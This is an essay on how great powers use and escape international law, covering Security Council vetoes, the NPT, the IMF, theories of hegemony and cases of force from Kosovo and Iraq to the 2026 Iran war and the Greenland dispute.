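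China's constitution does not specify how treaties rank against domestic law. Chinese courts regularly apply commercial treaties, such as the UN convention on the sale of goods. In 2002 the Supreme People's Court told judges in trade cases that when a Chinese law has more than one reasonable reading, they should choose the one that fits China's treaties, much as the *Charming Betsy* rule does. But Chinese courts do not generally let citizens enforce human rights treaties against the state. A 2023 law provides that carrying out treaties must not harm China's sovereignty, security or public interest, and the judges who would apply it answer to the Communist Party. Chinese companies and their foreign partners can therefore use international law against each other, but hardly ever against the government.

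Even independent judges can act only if somebody sues and the legislature leaves the rule in place. Suppose a government plans eight actions that are illegal under international law. Four of them harm somebody who is able and willing to sue. The judges agree to decide two of those cases, and the legislature changes the law before one of the two rulings takes effect. The courts then stop one action in eight. The chance of being stopped depends very little on how strong the state is abroad, so a dominant state with independent courts may be easier to restrain through its courts than a much weaker state without them. But its leaders can reduce that chance by keeping legal opinions secret or replacing the lawyers who write them.

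## Legal privileges of great powers and why they make law at all

A government that hides legal opinions or replaces its lawyers is trying to get around rules that bind it. A great power has less need to do this when a treaty gives it rights that other members lack.

### Unequal rights among equal states

Article 2(1) of the UN Charter bases the organisation on the "sovereign equality" of its members, but Article 27 gives the five permanent members of the Security Council a veto over decisions of substance. If Brazil invaded a neighbour while serving a two-year term on the Council, the other fourteen members could vote to impose sanctions, whereas Russia could veto them if it were the invader. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on how to settle it peacefully, but not when the vote is on sanctions or force. Amending the Charter requires the consent of all five permanent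 members, so none can lose its veto against its will.

Gowan notes that the major powers had settled many of the key questions before the founding conference met in San Francisco in 1945. *Great Powers in World Politics* describes an attempt there, led by Australia's foreign minister, H. V. Evatt, to limit the veto. His amendment failed by twenty votes to ten, with fifteen abstentions, after an American senator tore up a copy of the draft Charter to show what would happen without the veto. According to E-International Relations, some small states accepted the arrangement because they thought it served their interests, and others because they saw no way to stop it. They also had a good reason to accept it, since an organisation that tried to use force against the United States or the Soviet Union would have started the kind of war it existed to prevent.

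The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 defines a "nuclear-weapon state" as one that exploded a nuclear weapon before 1 January 1967, and it sets no deadline for these states to disarm. Only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China qualify. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept international inspections. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of negotiations "in good faith" on disarmament. France and China didn't join until 1992, but they still qualified as nuclear-weapon states. India, which first tested a device in 1974, could join only by giving up its weapons.

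In the IMF, votes mostly follow each member's financial quota. The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes, and the most important decisions need 85 per cent, so it can block them alone. In 2010 members agreed to give China and other growing economies a larger share, but the change took more than five years to take effect because the US Congress did not approve it until December 2015.

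The legal scholar Gerry Simpson calls arrangements like these "legalised hegemony". A small group of powerful states holds constitutional privileges and duties, weaker states recognise the group's superior status, and its members treat one another roughly as equals. Holding this status is not the same as being strong, since Germany and Japan have much larger economies than Russia but no veto.

### Law made mainly for others

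Vagts (2001), in *Hegemonic International Law*, asked what international law would look like if it openly reflected American predominance. In his view, lawyers would have to give up or seriously modify the equality of states and set aside the rule against intervening in other states' internal affairs. He did not expect law to disappear, because a hegemon (a state that leads or dominates others) has to tell other states what it expects and needs rules for its own trade.

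His best example is a 1903 treaty in which Cuba consented to American intervention to preserve its independence and maintain a government "adequate" to protect life, property and liberty. The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later served the Nazis, admired the vague wording because the stronger party would decide what it meant. American troops occupied Cuba again from 1906 to 1909.

A modern hegemon can get similar results through an international body. *Hegemonic International Law Revisited* (Alvarez, 2003) examines Resolution 1373, which the Security Council adopted seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The resolution required states to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets. A 1999 treaty already covered much of this and included more protections for accused people, but only four states had ratified it by the time of the attacks, whereas the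 resolution bound every UN member the evening it was adopted.

A Council committee also listed people whose assets every state had to freeze. By August 2002 the United States had supplied the vast majority of the list's roughly 200 names, amid complaints that it had not explained its criteria. Alvarez wrote that hegemony of this kind "leaves no fingerprints", because the hegemon can blame the Council and the weakness of the legal system for any abuse.

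The committee's list also shows that a hegemon gives up some control when it works through law. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the EU measure freezing the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because he had no fair chance to answer the case against him. The following year the Council, including the United States, created an ombudsperson to review such listings. If the United States had frozen Kadi's assets only under its own law, it would not have had to make this concession, but European banks would have had less reason to freeze them too.

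This trade-off is central to *International Law in Times of Hegemony* (Krisch 2005), which draws on Spanish, British and American dominance. Suppose a dominant state wants every port to scan cargo for explosives. Bargaining separately with 150 governments at $1 million each would cost it $150 million, while a treaty conference would cost $30 million. Governments that helped to write the treaty need less pressure to obey it, and the rule may survive after the state has lost its lead. *Imperial International Law* (Krisch 2004) calls these benefits regulation, pacification and stabilisation. But weaker states won't regard an institution as legitimate if it always does what the dominant state wants, so it needs some independence, which it can use against that state.

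Krisch therefore expected dominant states to use the law where it suits them, reshape it to give themselves a higher rank, and withdraw where it constrains them too much. In the 1990s the United States persuaded the UN Security Council, where it had a veto, to create criminal tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda, but it opposed the permanent International Criminal Court that other states created by treaty. As an observer, it also helped write a protocol on trade in genetically modified organisms without being bound by the result.

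Dominant states may also replace international law with their own. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay the United States almost $9 billion for handling transactions for Sudan, Iran and Cuba that violated American sanctions. No treaty required France to adopt those sanctions, but a large bank can't easily operate without dollars.

### The case that restraint pays

The political scientist Ikenberry, in *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, gives a more hopeful account of why strong states make law. After a great war, the winner can dominate other states, withdraw, or try to build an order they will support. Weaker states fear both domination and abandonment. If the winner joins institutions that limit its power and give them a say, they have less reason to arm against it. The winner accepts these limits while it is strong so that the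 same rules will protect it when it is weaker.

Suppose a victor expects to be dominant for 20 years and an ordinary power for the next 30. If it bullies others, it gains 10 a year while dominant, minus 3 for coercion, and only 2 a year after its decline. Its total is 7 × 20 + 2 × 30, or 200. If it accepts limits, it gains 6 a year while dominant, minus 0.5 for coercion, and 5 a year after its decline, because the institutions still protect its interests. Its total is then 5.5 × 20 + 5 × 30, or 260.

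Restraint loses this state 1.5 in each year of dominance and gains it 3 in each year after that. It therefore leaves the state better off overall if the weaker period lasts more than half as long as the dominant one. A state that expects to dominate forever has no such reason to hold back, and neither does a president who looks only four years ahead and compares 28 from bullying with 22 from restraint.

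The victor also has to convince others that it won't abandon the institutions as soon as they become inconvenient. Ikenberry argues that the institutions themselves provide this assurance, because leaving is hard even for the strongest member once allied armies share a command and companies have built factories for an open market. *Crisis of the Old Order* similarly describes a bargain after 1945 in which the United States supplied security and open markets, and the Western powers joined it in "pacts of mutual restraint". Ikenberry's hegemon has good reason to seek limits, whereas Krisch's accepts them reluctantly to gain legitimacy.

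### The settlements after 1945 and 1991

The United States made some real concessions after 1945, when it was by far the richest country and the only one with nuclear weapons. It joined a permanent alliance in Europe for the first time and let Western European governments discriminate against American goods while their economies recovered.

The United States was more cautious in its legal commitments. It had a veto in the UN Security Council and the largest vote in the IMF. It accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, except over domestic matters "as determined by the United States". The North Atlantic Treaty obliges each ally to help a victim of attack by taking "such action as it deems necessary". Congress never approved the charter of a proposed International Trade Organization. An essay by the Cato Institute calls the usual story of a liberal order ahistorical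 because it erases the violence and coercion of the period. American agents helped to overthrow the governments of Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954, so the United States showed the most restraint toward allies whose help it wanted against the Soviet Union.

The Soviet collapse in 1991 removed that motive, so the following years are a better test. NATO grew from 16 members to 32, though many realists had expected Western alliances to weaken. In 1995 the United States joined the WTO, whose judges could rule against it without its consent. Its WTO membership is the best evidence for Ikenberry, because the United States accepted one of its tightest legal limits when it had no serious rival.

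The 1991 Gulf War also partly supports him. Hakimi and Cogan (2025) point out in *The End of the U.S.-Backed International Order* that the United States could have defended Kuwait without the Council's authorization but sought it anyway. President George H. W. Bush then stopped short of Baghdad, and he later wrote that going further would have exceeded the UN's mandate and destroyed a precedent he hoped to set. He also stopped because he feared a costly occupation and the break-up of his coalition. American diplomats had used pressure as well as persuasion to win the Council's support, and the United States cut Yemen's aid after it voted against authorizing the war.

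Russia lost the Cold War and got a less generous settlement than West Germany and Japan had received after the Second World War. In 1997, NATO offered it consultation but no veto over the alliance's expansion. In the same decade, the United States did not join the treaty banning landmines, and the Senate rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests. Ikenberry accepts that the rise of a single superpower changed the basis of support for the order, though he thinks the United States still had reasons to work within rules.

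The record strongly supports him on one point, that legal arrangements preserve the position of declining powers. Britain and France kept their permanent seats after losing their empires, and Russia inherited the Soviet seat just before its economy shrank by about 40 per cent. But their protection came from the veto, which restrained them less than any other part of the settlement.

### The American attack on institutions

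Gemma Lligadas González, in Verfassungsblog's *Structural Rivalry, Hegemonic Contestation, and the Dynamic Resilience of International Law* (2026), argues that recent American policy has gone beyond the pattern Krisch described. The United States has imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court and on UN human rights experts, which suggests to her that it is trying to undermine institutions, not just leave them. It has also pressed other states to quit the Court, according to Vásquez Cobo's *Structural Interference* (2026). Governments routinely argue over what rules mean, but *The Contested Authority and Legitimacy of International Law* warns that an attack on the law's authority can destroy the conditions that make the law effective.

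The United States has been selective in its attack. In November 2025 it persuaded the Council to endorse its plan for Gaza and authorize an international force there, by thirteen votes to none, with Russia and China abstaining. Earlier that year its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he wanted to expand American leadership in the IMF and the World Bank. The Criminal Court and the WTO's appeals court have suffered most, and the United States cannot veto the rulings of either. This fits Krisch's theory rather well, since he expected a dominant state to prefer institutions that give it a higher rank. His theory explains less well why a state would try to drive others out of a court it never joined. The most likely reason is that the court can still prosecute American citizens or those of allied states.

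A bigger problem for Ikenberry's theory is that the United States isn't strengthening institutions that could protect it later, as it should be if its power is declining relative to China's. Lligadas González also thinks it should. Ikenberry could reply that American leaders are short-sighted, or that they don't expect the country to decline. His theory would still describe what a prudent state should do, but it wouldn't predict what a dominant state will do.

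It is also unclear whether the institutions can outlast American support. Hakimi and Cogan report that the United States gave more than $21 billion to 179 international bodies in the 2022 fiscal year. They argue that American power and the post-war legal order strengthened each other, and they expect some established rules to be in danger without that power. Manulak (2026), in *The United Nations Was Built for a Multipolar World*, is more hopeful and thinks a wider spread of power may help the UN provide collective security.

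### How Russia and China use the same privileges

Russia and China have presented themselves as defenders of international law while the United States attacks it, most visibly at a 2025 summit of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. But Heller (2025), in *The Great Powers and the Formation of International Law*, warns that when either country insists that a treaty mention "sovereignty", it probably means a state's power to ignore individual rights that international law guarantees.

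Both use the veto much as the United States does, to protect themselves and their partners. On 25 February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution, supported by eleven members, that deplored its invasion of Ukraine. In March 2024, while buying North Korean shells for that war, it vetoed the renewal of an expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. Russia had voted for those sanctions and could not repeal them without the consent of the other permanent members, but it could stop the Council's experts from reporting who broke them.

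China has used its veto less often, sometimes for purposes that had little to do with the country under discussion. In January 1997 it blocked military observers for a ceasefire in Guatemala, which had diplomatic relations with Taiwan. It relented ten days later, after Guatemala gave it assurances. In the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which it founded, China has also copied the blocking power that the United States holds in the IMF. It has about 26 per cent of the votes, and major decisions need 75 per cent.

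Russia has borrowed an American reading of the NPT as well. The treaty forbids nuclear states from transferring their nuclear weapons to anyone. The United States has long kept nuclear bombs in allied countries in Europe, arguing that this is not a transfer because it retains control of them. Russia used the same argument in 2023 when it announced that it was placing nuclear weapons in Belarus.

### Telling restraint from legitimation

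Weaker states may consent to a bargain whether or not it restrains the strong, so their consent is little evidence that it does. Better evidence is that the strong state owes something definite, that a body it doesn't control can rule against it, and that the other states can withhold something from it if it cheats.

| Arrangement | What the strongest members owe | Who decides whether they have complied | What other members can do |
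|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | Respect for the same ban on force | The Council, where they have a veto | Debate the breach in the General Assembly |
| NPT | Good-faith talks on disarmament | No body with power to order it | Leave, and perhaps build weapons |
| IMF | More of the money | A board where they have the most votes | Save or borrow elsewhere |
| WTO until 2019 | Obedience to the same trade rules | Judges whose rulings they could not veto | Retaliate in proportion to the breach |

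The NPT is the hardest to classify. The number of nuclear warheads in the world fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 now. The United States and Russia made most of these cuts through treaties with each other, more because the Cold War was ending than because other NPT members complained, so the cuts are not clear evidence that the NPT restrained them. It would be good evidence of restraint if a nuclear state cancelled a weapon it wanted because other members were threatening to leave the treaty.

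The WTO comes closest to a bargain that restrained powerful states, as the end of the American steel tariffs suggests. But the consensus rule that let the United States empty the WTO's appeals court had existed from the start, although it looked like a formality for more than twenty years.

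## Great powers' uses of force from Kosovo to Iran

A permanent member of the Security Council risks less than other states when it breaks the UN Charter's ban on force, because it has a veto. Russia and the United States have still given legal reasons for almost every war they have started since the 1990s. The law constrained them if it changed their decision to fight, or at least the timing, the form of the operation or the choice of partners.

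### Kosovo and Iraq

In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia, whose forces were killing and expelling ethnic Albanians in the province of Kosovo. The UN Security Council had not authorized force, and Russia would have vetoed any resolution that did. The allies never agreed on a legal argument. Britain said that a state could use force to prevent a humanitarian catastrophe. The United States listed its reasons for this war but avoided stating a general rule that other countries could also have used.

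The UN Security Council rejected a Russian resolution demanding an end to NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia by twelve votes to three, with only China and Namibia joining Russia in favour. Yugoslavia gave in after 78 days of bombing, which killed about 500 civilians, and the Council then authorized an international force for Kosovo. Yugoslavia sued ten NATO members at the International Court of Justice, but the court dismissed every case for lack of jurisdiction, so the allies faced few consequences for breaking the UN Charter.

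When the British foreign secretary mentioned his lawyers' doubts about the Kosovo war, US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright reportedly told him, "Get new lawyers!" The law professor Mary Ellen O'Connell recounts the exchange in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Defending international law in the attacks on Iran*. Lawyers had more influence over the choice of targets, which several allied governments reviewed, but those governments also feared that pictures of dead civilians would turn voters against the war.

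The United States and Britain had a more conventional argument for invading Iraq in 2003. The Council had authorized force against Iraq in 1990, after it invaded Kuwait, and had made disarmament a condition of the 1991 ceasefire. In November 2002 it unanimously found Iraq in "material breach". The two governments claimed that this breach revived the 1990 authorization. Most international lawyers replied that only the Council could revive it. The allies sought another resolution but withdrew their draft in March 2003, because they could not find the nine votes they needed and France had said it would veto the resolution.

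Peter Goldsmith, the British attorney general (not the American sceptic Jack Goldsmith), advised the prime minister on 7 March that there was a "reasonable case" for war without another resolution, but that getting one would be safest. Admiral Michael Boyce, the head of the armed forces, wanted a plain yes or no because he feared his soldiers might face prosecution. On 17 March Goldsmith told Parliament in a short written answer that the war would be legal, leaving out his doubts. The House of Commons approved the war the next day by 412 votes to 149. Elizabeth Wilmshurst, a senior Foreign Office lawyer, resigned.

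Britain would probably have stayed out of the 2003 invasion of Iraq if Lord Goldsmith, its attorney general, had advised that the war was unlawful, but that would not have stopped the invasion. Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, had already said in public that the United States could manage without British troops.

Turkey stayed out of the 2003 war against Iraq, although the United States offered it billions of dollars in aid to let about 62,000 soldiers pass through and open a northern front. Turkey's constitution lets parliament admit foreign troops only in cases that are legitimate under international law, and the president, a former constitutional judge, thought that this required a new UN resolution. On 1 March, 264 deputies voted for the motion, 250 voted against and 19 abstained, leaving it three votes short of the required majority of those present. Most Turks strongly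 opposed the war, and many deputies would have voted no regardless of the law. But if legal doubts swayed even three of the 269 who voted against or abstained, the law prevented the United States from opening the northern front. An American division's tanks and other equipment waited for weeks on ships off Turkey while its soldiers stayed at their base in Texas, before both went to Kuwait.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq began on or close to the date its planners wanted. Almost 4,500 American soldiers and well over 100,000 Iraqis died in the war and the occupation, mostly for reasons unrelated to the war's illegality. The war's funding is easier to connect with the law. In 1991, when the United States fought Iraq with Security Council authorization, its partners paid about $54 billion of the $61 billion cost. In 2003 it paid for nearly everything itself, and India refused to send a division to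 help with the occupation without an explicit UN mandate. Some of the difference arose because Saudi Arabia and Kuwait had far more to fear from Iraq in 1991.

### Russia's wars against its neighbours

On the night of 7 August 2008, Georgia attacked the capital of South Ossetia, a breakaway region where Russia had peacekeepers. Russia drove the Georgians out and then advanced deep into Georgia itself. It said it was acting in self-defence and protecting its citizens, many of whom had received their Russian passports only a few years earlier. It also accused Georgia of genocide and said 2,000 people had died, though its own investigators later counted 162 civilian deaths.

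An inquiry for the EU found that Georgia's attack was unlawful and that Russia could defend its peacekeepers, but that Russia's advance had gone far beyond defending them. Neither the UN Security Council nor the General Assembly condemned the invasion. The EU suspended talks on a partnership with Russia but resumed them before the end of 2008, and in 2009 President Obama offered to "reset" relations. The most lasting penalty was that only a handful of states recognised Georgia's breakaway regions, South Ossetia and Abkhazia, as independent.

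Russia took Crimea from Ukraine in early 2014 with soldiers who wore no insignia, and President Vladimir Putin at first denied that they were Russian. After a hurried referendum, Russia annexed the peninsula, citing the Crimeans' right of self-determination and the West's support for Kosovo's independence. Thirteen members of the UN Security Council voted to declare the referendum invalid, but Russia vetoed the resolution. The General Assembly adopted a similar text by 100 votes to 11, with 58 abstentions. The other members of the G8, a club of large industrial economies, expelled Russia. The EU hesitated to impose broad economic sanctions until a Russian missile shot down an airliner over eastern Ukraine in July, killing 298 people. In 2015 European companies agreed to build a second gas pipeline from Russia to Germany.

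Russia paid more attention to legal form when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Putin recognised two separatist "republics" in eastern Ukraine on 21 February, and three days later he invoked Article 51 to justify invading in their defence. He also accused Ukraine of genocide, a claim that D'Alessandra (2026), in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*, calls baseless. Russian troops then advanced on Kyiv, although defending two eastern provinces did not require it. The law seems to have had little effect beyond leading Russia to recognise the republics before it invaded.

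After Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, the General Assembly demanded that Russia withdraw, by 141 votes to 5 with 35 abstentions. In October, 143 states voted to reject Russia's annexation of four more Ukrainian regions. Three years after the invasion, only 93 states voted for another resolution demanding withdrawal, and the United States voted against it.

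Many of the 141 states kept trading with Russia as before. The states that imposed serious sanctions were mostly rich democracies allied with one another, and they had their own reasons to fear a Russian victory. They froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, said the following month that nobody predicting the sanctions could have foreseen this. A penalty cannot deter a government that does not expect it, but the next government that considers an invasion will have to take the risk of a freeze into account.

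International law also protected Russia's frozen central bank reserves from seizure. A foreign central bank's property is generally immune, and Belgium, where a securities depository holds most of the reserves, feared lawsuits and Russian retaliation. In 2024 the G7 countries agreed to lend Ukraine $50 billion and to repay the loan from the income on the reserves. In December 2025 EU leaders failed to agree on lending Ukraine the reserves themselves and decided to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine instead.

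Russia lost some diplomatic support over the war, even among its allies. Kazakhstan, which has a large Russian minority, sent no troops and refused to recognise the separatist republics. It had an obvious interest in the rule that borders should not change by force, regardless of its view of the Charter.

### Two American operations

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. In the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (2025), acting ambassador Dorothy Shea invoked the collective self-defence of Israel to justify the bombing. She stressed that the strikes had targeted only the nuclear programme and wrote that Iran had refused to negotiate in good faith.

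Some lawyers defended the attack on Iran by arguing that a state may strike at the "last window of opportunity" before an enemy gets a nuclear weapon. O'Connell replied that there was no evidence that Iran had decided to build one. The United States had rejected a similar argument in 1981, when it joined a unanimous Security Council vote condemning Israel for bombing an Iraqi reactor. This time the Council took no action. Iran gave warning before it fired missiles at an American base in Qatar, and nobody was killed.

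The raid on Caracas on 3 January 2026 killed at least 75 Venezuelans and Cubans. The American ambassador to the UN, Michael Waltz, called it a law enforcement operation, which describes its purpose but gives no legal basis for attacking another country. Chatham House's *The US capture of President Nicolás Maduro* (2026) finds no better argument. Drug trafficking is not an armed attack that would justify self-defence. Some African organisations have authorised force to reverse coups, but no international body had given the United States a mandate in Venezuela. The United States had avoided claiming a right to restore democracy when it invaded Grenada in 1983 and Panama in 1989, because it feared that other countries would copy the argument.

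The legal case for invading Panama was weak, but stronger than the case for the 2026 raid on Caracas. According to Just Security's *International Law and the U.S. Military and Law Enforcement Operations in Venezuela*, Noriega's forces had killed an American serviceman, and the United States said that Panama's elected government welcomed the invasion. The General Assembly condemned the invasion by 75 votes to 20. The Security Council met two days after the Caracas raid but adopted nothing. The Venezuelan army could not strike back, no major ally imposed a penalty, and a measure to restrict further US action failed on a tied vote in the House of Representatives.

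Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* argues that this success emboldened Trump to attack Iran. He reportedly almost attacked soon after the raid, but waited because Israel and American commanders thought their defences against Iranian missiles weren't ready. The eventual date reportedly depended on a chance to kill Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Omani mediators had expected technical talks to continue the following week. If the law had influenced the timing, the United States would more likely have waited for those talks.

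### The letter of 10 March 2026

The United States and Israel began the war on 28 February 2026 and killed Khamenei in the opening strikes. Waltz set out the American position in the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026). He claimed that the United States was acting in self-defence and in collective self-defence of Israel, and called the war "the latest stage in the ongoing international armed conflict" that Shea had described in 2025. He listed Iranian misdeeds going back to the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979.

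The State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, developed the theory in a memorandum of 21 April, which appears in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). He argued that attacks by Iran and its proxies, including Iran's 2024 missile attacks on Israel, had started a conflict that was certainly under way by June 2025. In his view, a conflict ends only when the fighting has stopped with some stability and permanence. He wrote that the ceasefire of June 2025 did not meet that standard because it was a pause for negotiations and all sides kept planning for more fighting. He also argued that a state already defending itself lawfully does not have to show a new or imminent attack before each operation.

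Under this theory, Rubinstein did not need to claim that Iran was about to attack in February 2026, and he said expressly that the United States was not relying on such a claim. He also did not cite any Iranian attack on either country since the ceasefire.

Critics reply that the theory confuses two bodies of law. *Jus ad bellum* governs when a state may resort to force, while *jus in bello* governs how it must fight and treat its prisoners. Lawyers apply the rules on prisoners and civilians at the slightest outbreak of fighting because those rules exist to protect people. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* notes that, in the Red Cross's view, capturing a single soldier may be enough to create an armed conflict.

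Suppose two neighbours exchange fire at a border post, and the side that fired first holds a captured soldier for three years. The Geneva Conventions protect the prisoner the whole time. If the conflict also preserved the right of self-defence, the other side could bomb its neighbour's capital in the third year, even if it had not been attacked again. Russia could make a similar argument about its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, because the two countries had been in an armed conflict since 2014, but hardly anyone thinks this made the invasion legal.

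The American government had also said repeatedly that the earlier war was over. Rubinstein wrote that no party had declared an end to hostilities, but Trump had announced the "Official END" of the war in June 2025. That October the State Department listed the war between Iran and Israel among eight that it said he had ended. The critic adds that if the conflict had continued since June, the president would long ago have exceeded the 1973 law's sixty-day limit on hostilities.

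Rubinstein relied mainly on a 2016 speech by one of his predecessors, Brian Egan, who had said that a state fighting an armed group need not reassess whether an attack is imminent before every action. Egan did not say that the state could stop asking whether force was necessary and proportionate, and a government document from the same year said that both requirements still applied in a continuing conflict. Rubinstein answered that the war would meet them anyway, given Iran's record and the danger of a nuclear weapon.

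Armed groups that Iran supported carried out many of the attacks on his list. The International Court of Justice held in the Nicaragua case that a state doesn't commit an armed attack merely by giving such groups weapons or supplies. The United States benefited from that part of the judgment, because it had given weapons to rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. Iran fired the missiles of 2024 after Israel bombed an Iranian government building in Damascus and later killed a Hamas leader in Tehran and an Iranian general in Lebanon.

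The eight-month pause in fighting weakens the American theory, which is more reasonable for short pauses. A country under daily bombardment does not lose its right to respond because the enemy pauses briefly to reload. The Israeli scholars Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, whom D'Alessandra quotes, thought arguments about a continuing attack were among the best available, but they found the new war harder to justify after the ceasefire and after the 2025 strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme.

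The administration had also tried other explanations. Trump spoke at times of protecting Iranian protesters and changing the regime. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on 2 March that Israel was going to attack anyway and that Iran would then have hit American forces, so the United States struck first. He later retracted this. A state that helps start a war can't claim self-defence against the retaliation it expects from the victim. The changing reasons suggest that officials were looking for a justification after Trump had made the decision.

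### Who condemned whom

At an emergency Security Council meeting on the first day of the war, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, cited the Charter's ban on force and condemned both the American and Israeli strikes and Iran's attacks on its neighbours, according to PassBlue's *UN Security Council Falls Short of Fully Condemning US-Israeli Attack on Iran* (2026). The Council condemned only Iran, in a resolution on 11 March demanding that it stop attacking the Gulf states and Jordan. The resolution passed by thirteen votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. AFP's *UN Security Council demands Iran halt attacks on Gulf states* (2026) notes that it did not mention the American or Israeli strikes.

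According to The Online Citizen's *UN Security Council condemns Iran's attacks on Gulf states and Jordan* (2026), 135 states co-sponsored the resolution condemning the attacks. A Russian draft that called for a general ceasefire got only four votes. The Council had good grounds to condemn Iran's attacks, because the countries it fired at had not attacked it. But the resolution left out who had started the war.

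Britain, Germany, Canada and Spain all condemned Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, imposed sanctions and sent Ukraine weapons. Their responses to American uses of force varied much more.

| Ally | Response to the seizure of Maduro | First response to the strikes on Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Would not call it illegal | Refused the use of its bases, then allowed it within limits |
| Germany | Called the legal assessment "complex" | Said it had not taken part, without condemning the strikes |
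| Canada | Welcomed the chance of democracy and urged respect for the law | Said it supported the United States |
| Spain | Rejected it as contrary to the Charter | Restricted military cooperation |

Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026) attributes this restraint largely to fear. Trump had threatened critics with tariffs and worse, and Europe still needed American protection against Russia. Some allies also disliked the Venezuelan and Iranian governments enough to welcome the result. The legal merits can't explain the pattern, since the raid on Caracas was about as clear a breach as the invasion of Ukraine, though on a far smaller scale.

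Britain's response is the best evidence that the law changed anything in the Iran war. Prime Minister Keir Starmer refused an American request to launch the first strikes from British bases. On 1 March he accepted a narrower request, and in *PM statement on Iran* (Starmer, 2026) he justified it as the collective self-defence of Gulf states that Iran was attacking. American aircraft could use the bases to bomb missile depots and launchers but not, for example, to kill Iranian leaders (The Irish Times, *Starmer's cautious Iran policy sparks Tory fury and Trump disappointment*, 2026). Starmer told Parliament that one lesson of Iraq was that offensive action needed a legal basis and a plan for what came afterwards. He would not say whether the first strikes were illegal.

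The limits may have been hard to enforce. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) doubts that anyone can separate defensive from offensive missions so neatly during a war. The refusal also did not prevent the opening attack, which the United States carried out from elsewhere. Starmer's decision is therefore clearer evidence that the law limits an ally's help than that it limits the United States.

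By November the Pentagon put the war's military cost at $48.3 billion. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, which caused a worldwide fuel shortage. The Irish Times' *More trouble in the Strait* (2026) reported that the Gulf states had lost faith in American protection. On 3 December fighting continued at sea, and an American blockade had turned back 163 commercial ships, according to CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*. Trump's party had lost control of Congress in November, partly because of the war.

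Nearly all of this harm came from Iran's missiles and mines, and from voters who disliked high prices. Iran would have closed the strait even if the Security Council had authorized the war. The European governments' refusal to help reopen the strait by force is the part most plausibly due to the law, though they might also have refused to join a lawful war that was going badly.

### The retreat over Greenland

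In January 2026 Trump seemed ready to take Greenland from Denmark, an ally. He said he would get the island "the easy way" or "the hard way", and on 6 January the White House said using the military was always an option. Several European countries then sent small groups of soldiers to Greenland. On 17 January Trump announced tariffs of 10 per cent on eight of these countries, including Denmark, rising to 25 per cent in June unless they agreed to a sale. Four days later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said he would not use force. That evening, after meeting NATO's secretary general, he dropped the tariffs and announced the framework of a future deal on the island.

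If Trump had ordered an invasion of Greenland, American lawyers would have had very few legal arguments for it. The United States had accepted Danish control of the whole island in 1916, when it bought what are now the US Virgin Islands from Denmark. An international court upheld Denmark's title against a Norwegian claim in 1933. Greenland had attacked nobody, and its people plainly did not want to join the United States. European leaders cited sovereignty and the inviolability of borders in a joint statement on 6 January, three days after most of them had avoided saying whether the Caracas raid was legal.

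Other pressures fit the timing of the retreat better. The EU was preparing duties on €93 billion of American goods. On 20 January, the day before Trump spoke in Davos, American shares had their worst day in months. Several Republican senators opposed him, and an attack on Denmark would probably have destroyed NATO. He may also never have meant to invade, and may have made the threat to get a better offer.

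The law may have mattered most by reducing what the United States would gain from taking Greenland. Suppose full ownership of the island is worth 50 to the United States, and the 1951 defence agreement already gives it military access worth 40. An invasion would then gain it only 10, which is easily less than it would lose from the end of an alliance or a trade war with Europe. Without the agreement, the gain would be 50. Trump said that ownership mattered to him in itself, so he may have valued the difference at more than 10. Even so, retaliation and the markets explain what he did in January better than respect for the Charter does.

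### What legal reasons prove

Some lawyers are reassured that governments try to justify their wars. O'Connell thought the strikes of June 2025 illegal, but she valued the fact that their defenders also argued from international law and did not simply claim that might makes right. On this view, a government that claims self-defence accepts that it needs a justification and gives others a standard to hold it to. The United States' reluctance to claim a right of pro-democratic invasion in Grenada and Panama supports this, because a government that thought legal arguments were empty would not have worried about who else might use them.

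Goldsmith and Posner would answer that states lose almost nothing by offering legal justifications. Russia sent the Security Council a letter claiming self-defence under Article 51 on the day it invaded Ukraine, and the letter did nothing to protect Ukrainians. O'Connell herself thinks that years of inventive excuses for Kosovo, Iraq and later wars have done damage, because leaders learned from them that a lawyer can always find a way round the ban on force.

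There is better evidence that law constrained a government if it held back from actions its justification did not cover. Starmer's argument covered missile launchers, and he allowed American aircraft to attack only missile sites from British bases. Putin sent his army to Kyiv, although his argument covered only two provinces. The American strikes of June 2025 stayed within the aim Shea described, but Trump may have wanted a short operation for other reasons. In 2026 the United States set out to destroy Iran's navy and missile industry as well, and Waltz's appeal to 47 years of hostility was broad enough to cover almost any use of force.

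The two readings are partly compatible, because a legal pretext is useful only if somebody would withhold help without it. Boyce wanted assurance that the war was legal before he sent his soldiers to Iraq, and some Turkish deputies probably wanted the same before they admitted foreign troops. The rule had some force for them, but it could affect the United States only to the extent that the United States needed their help.

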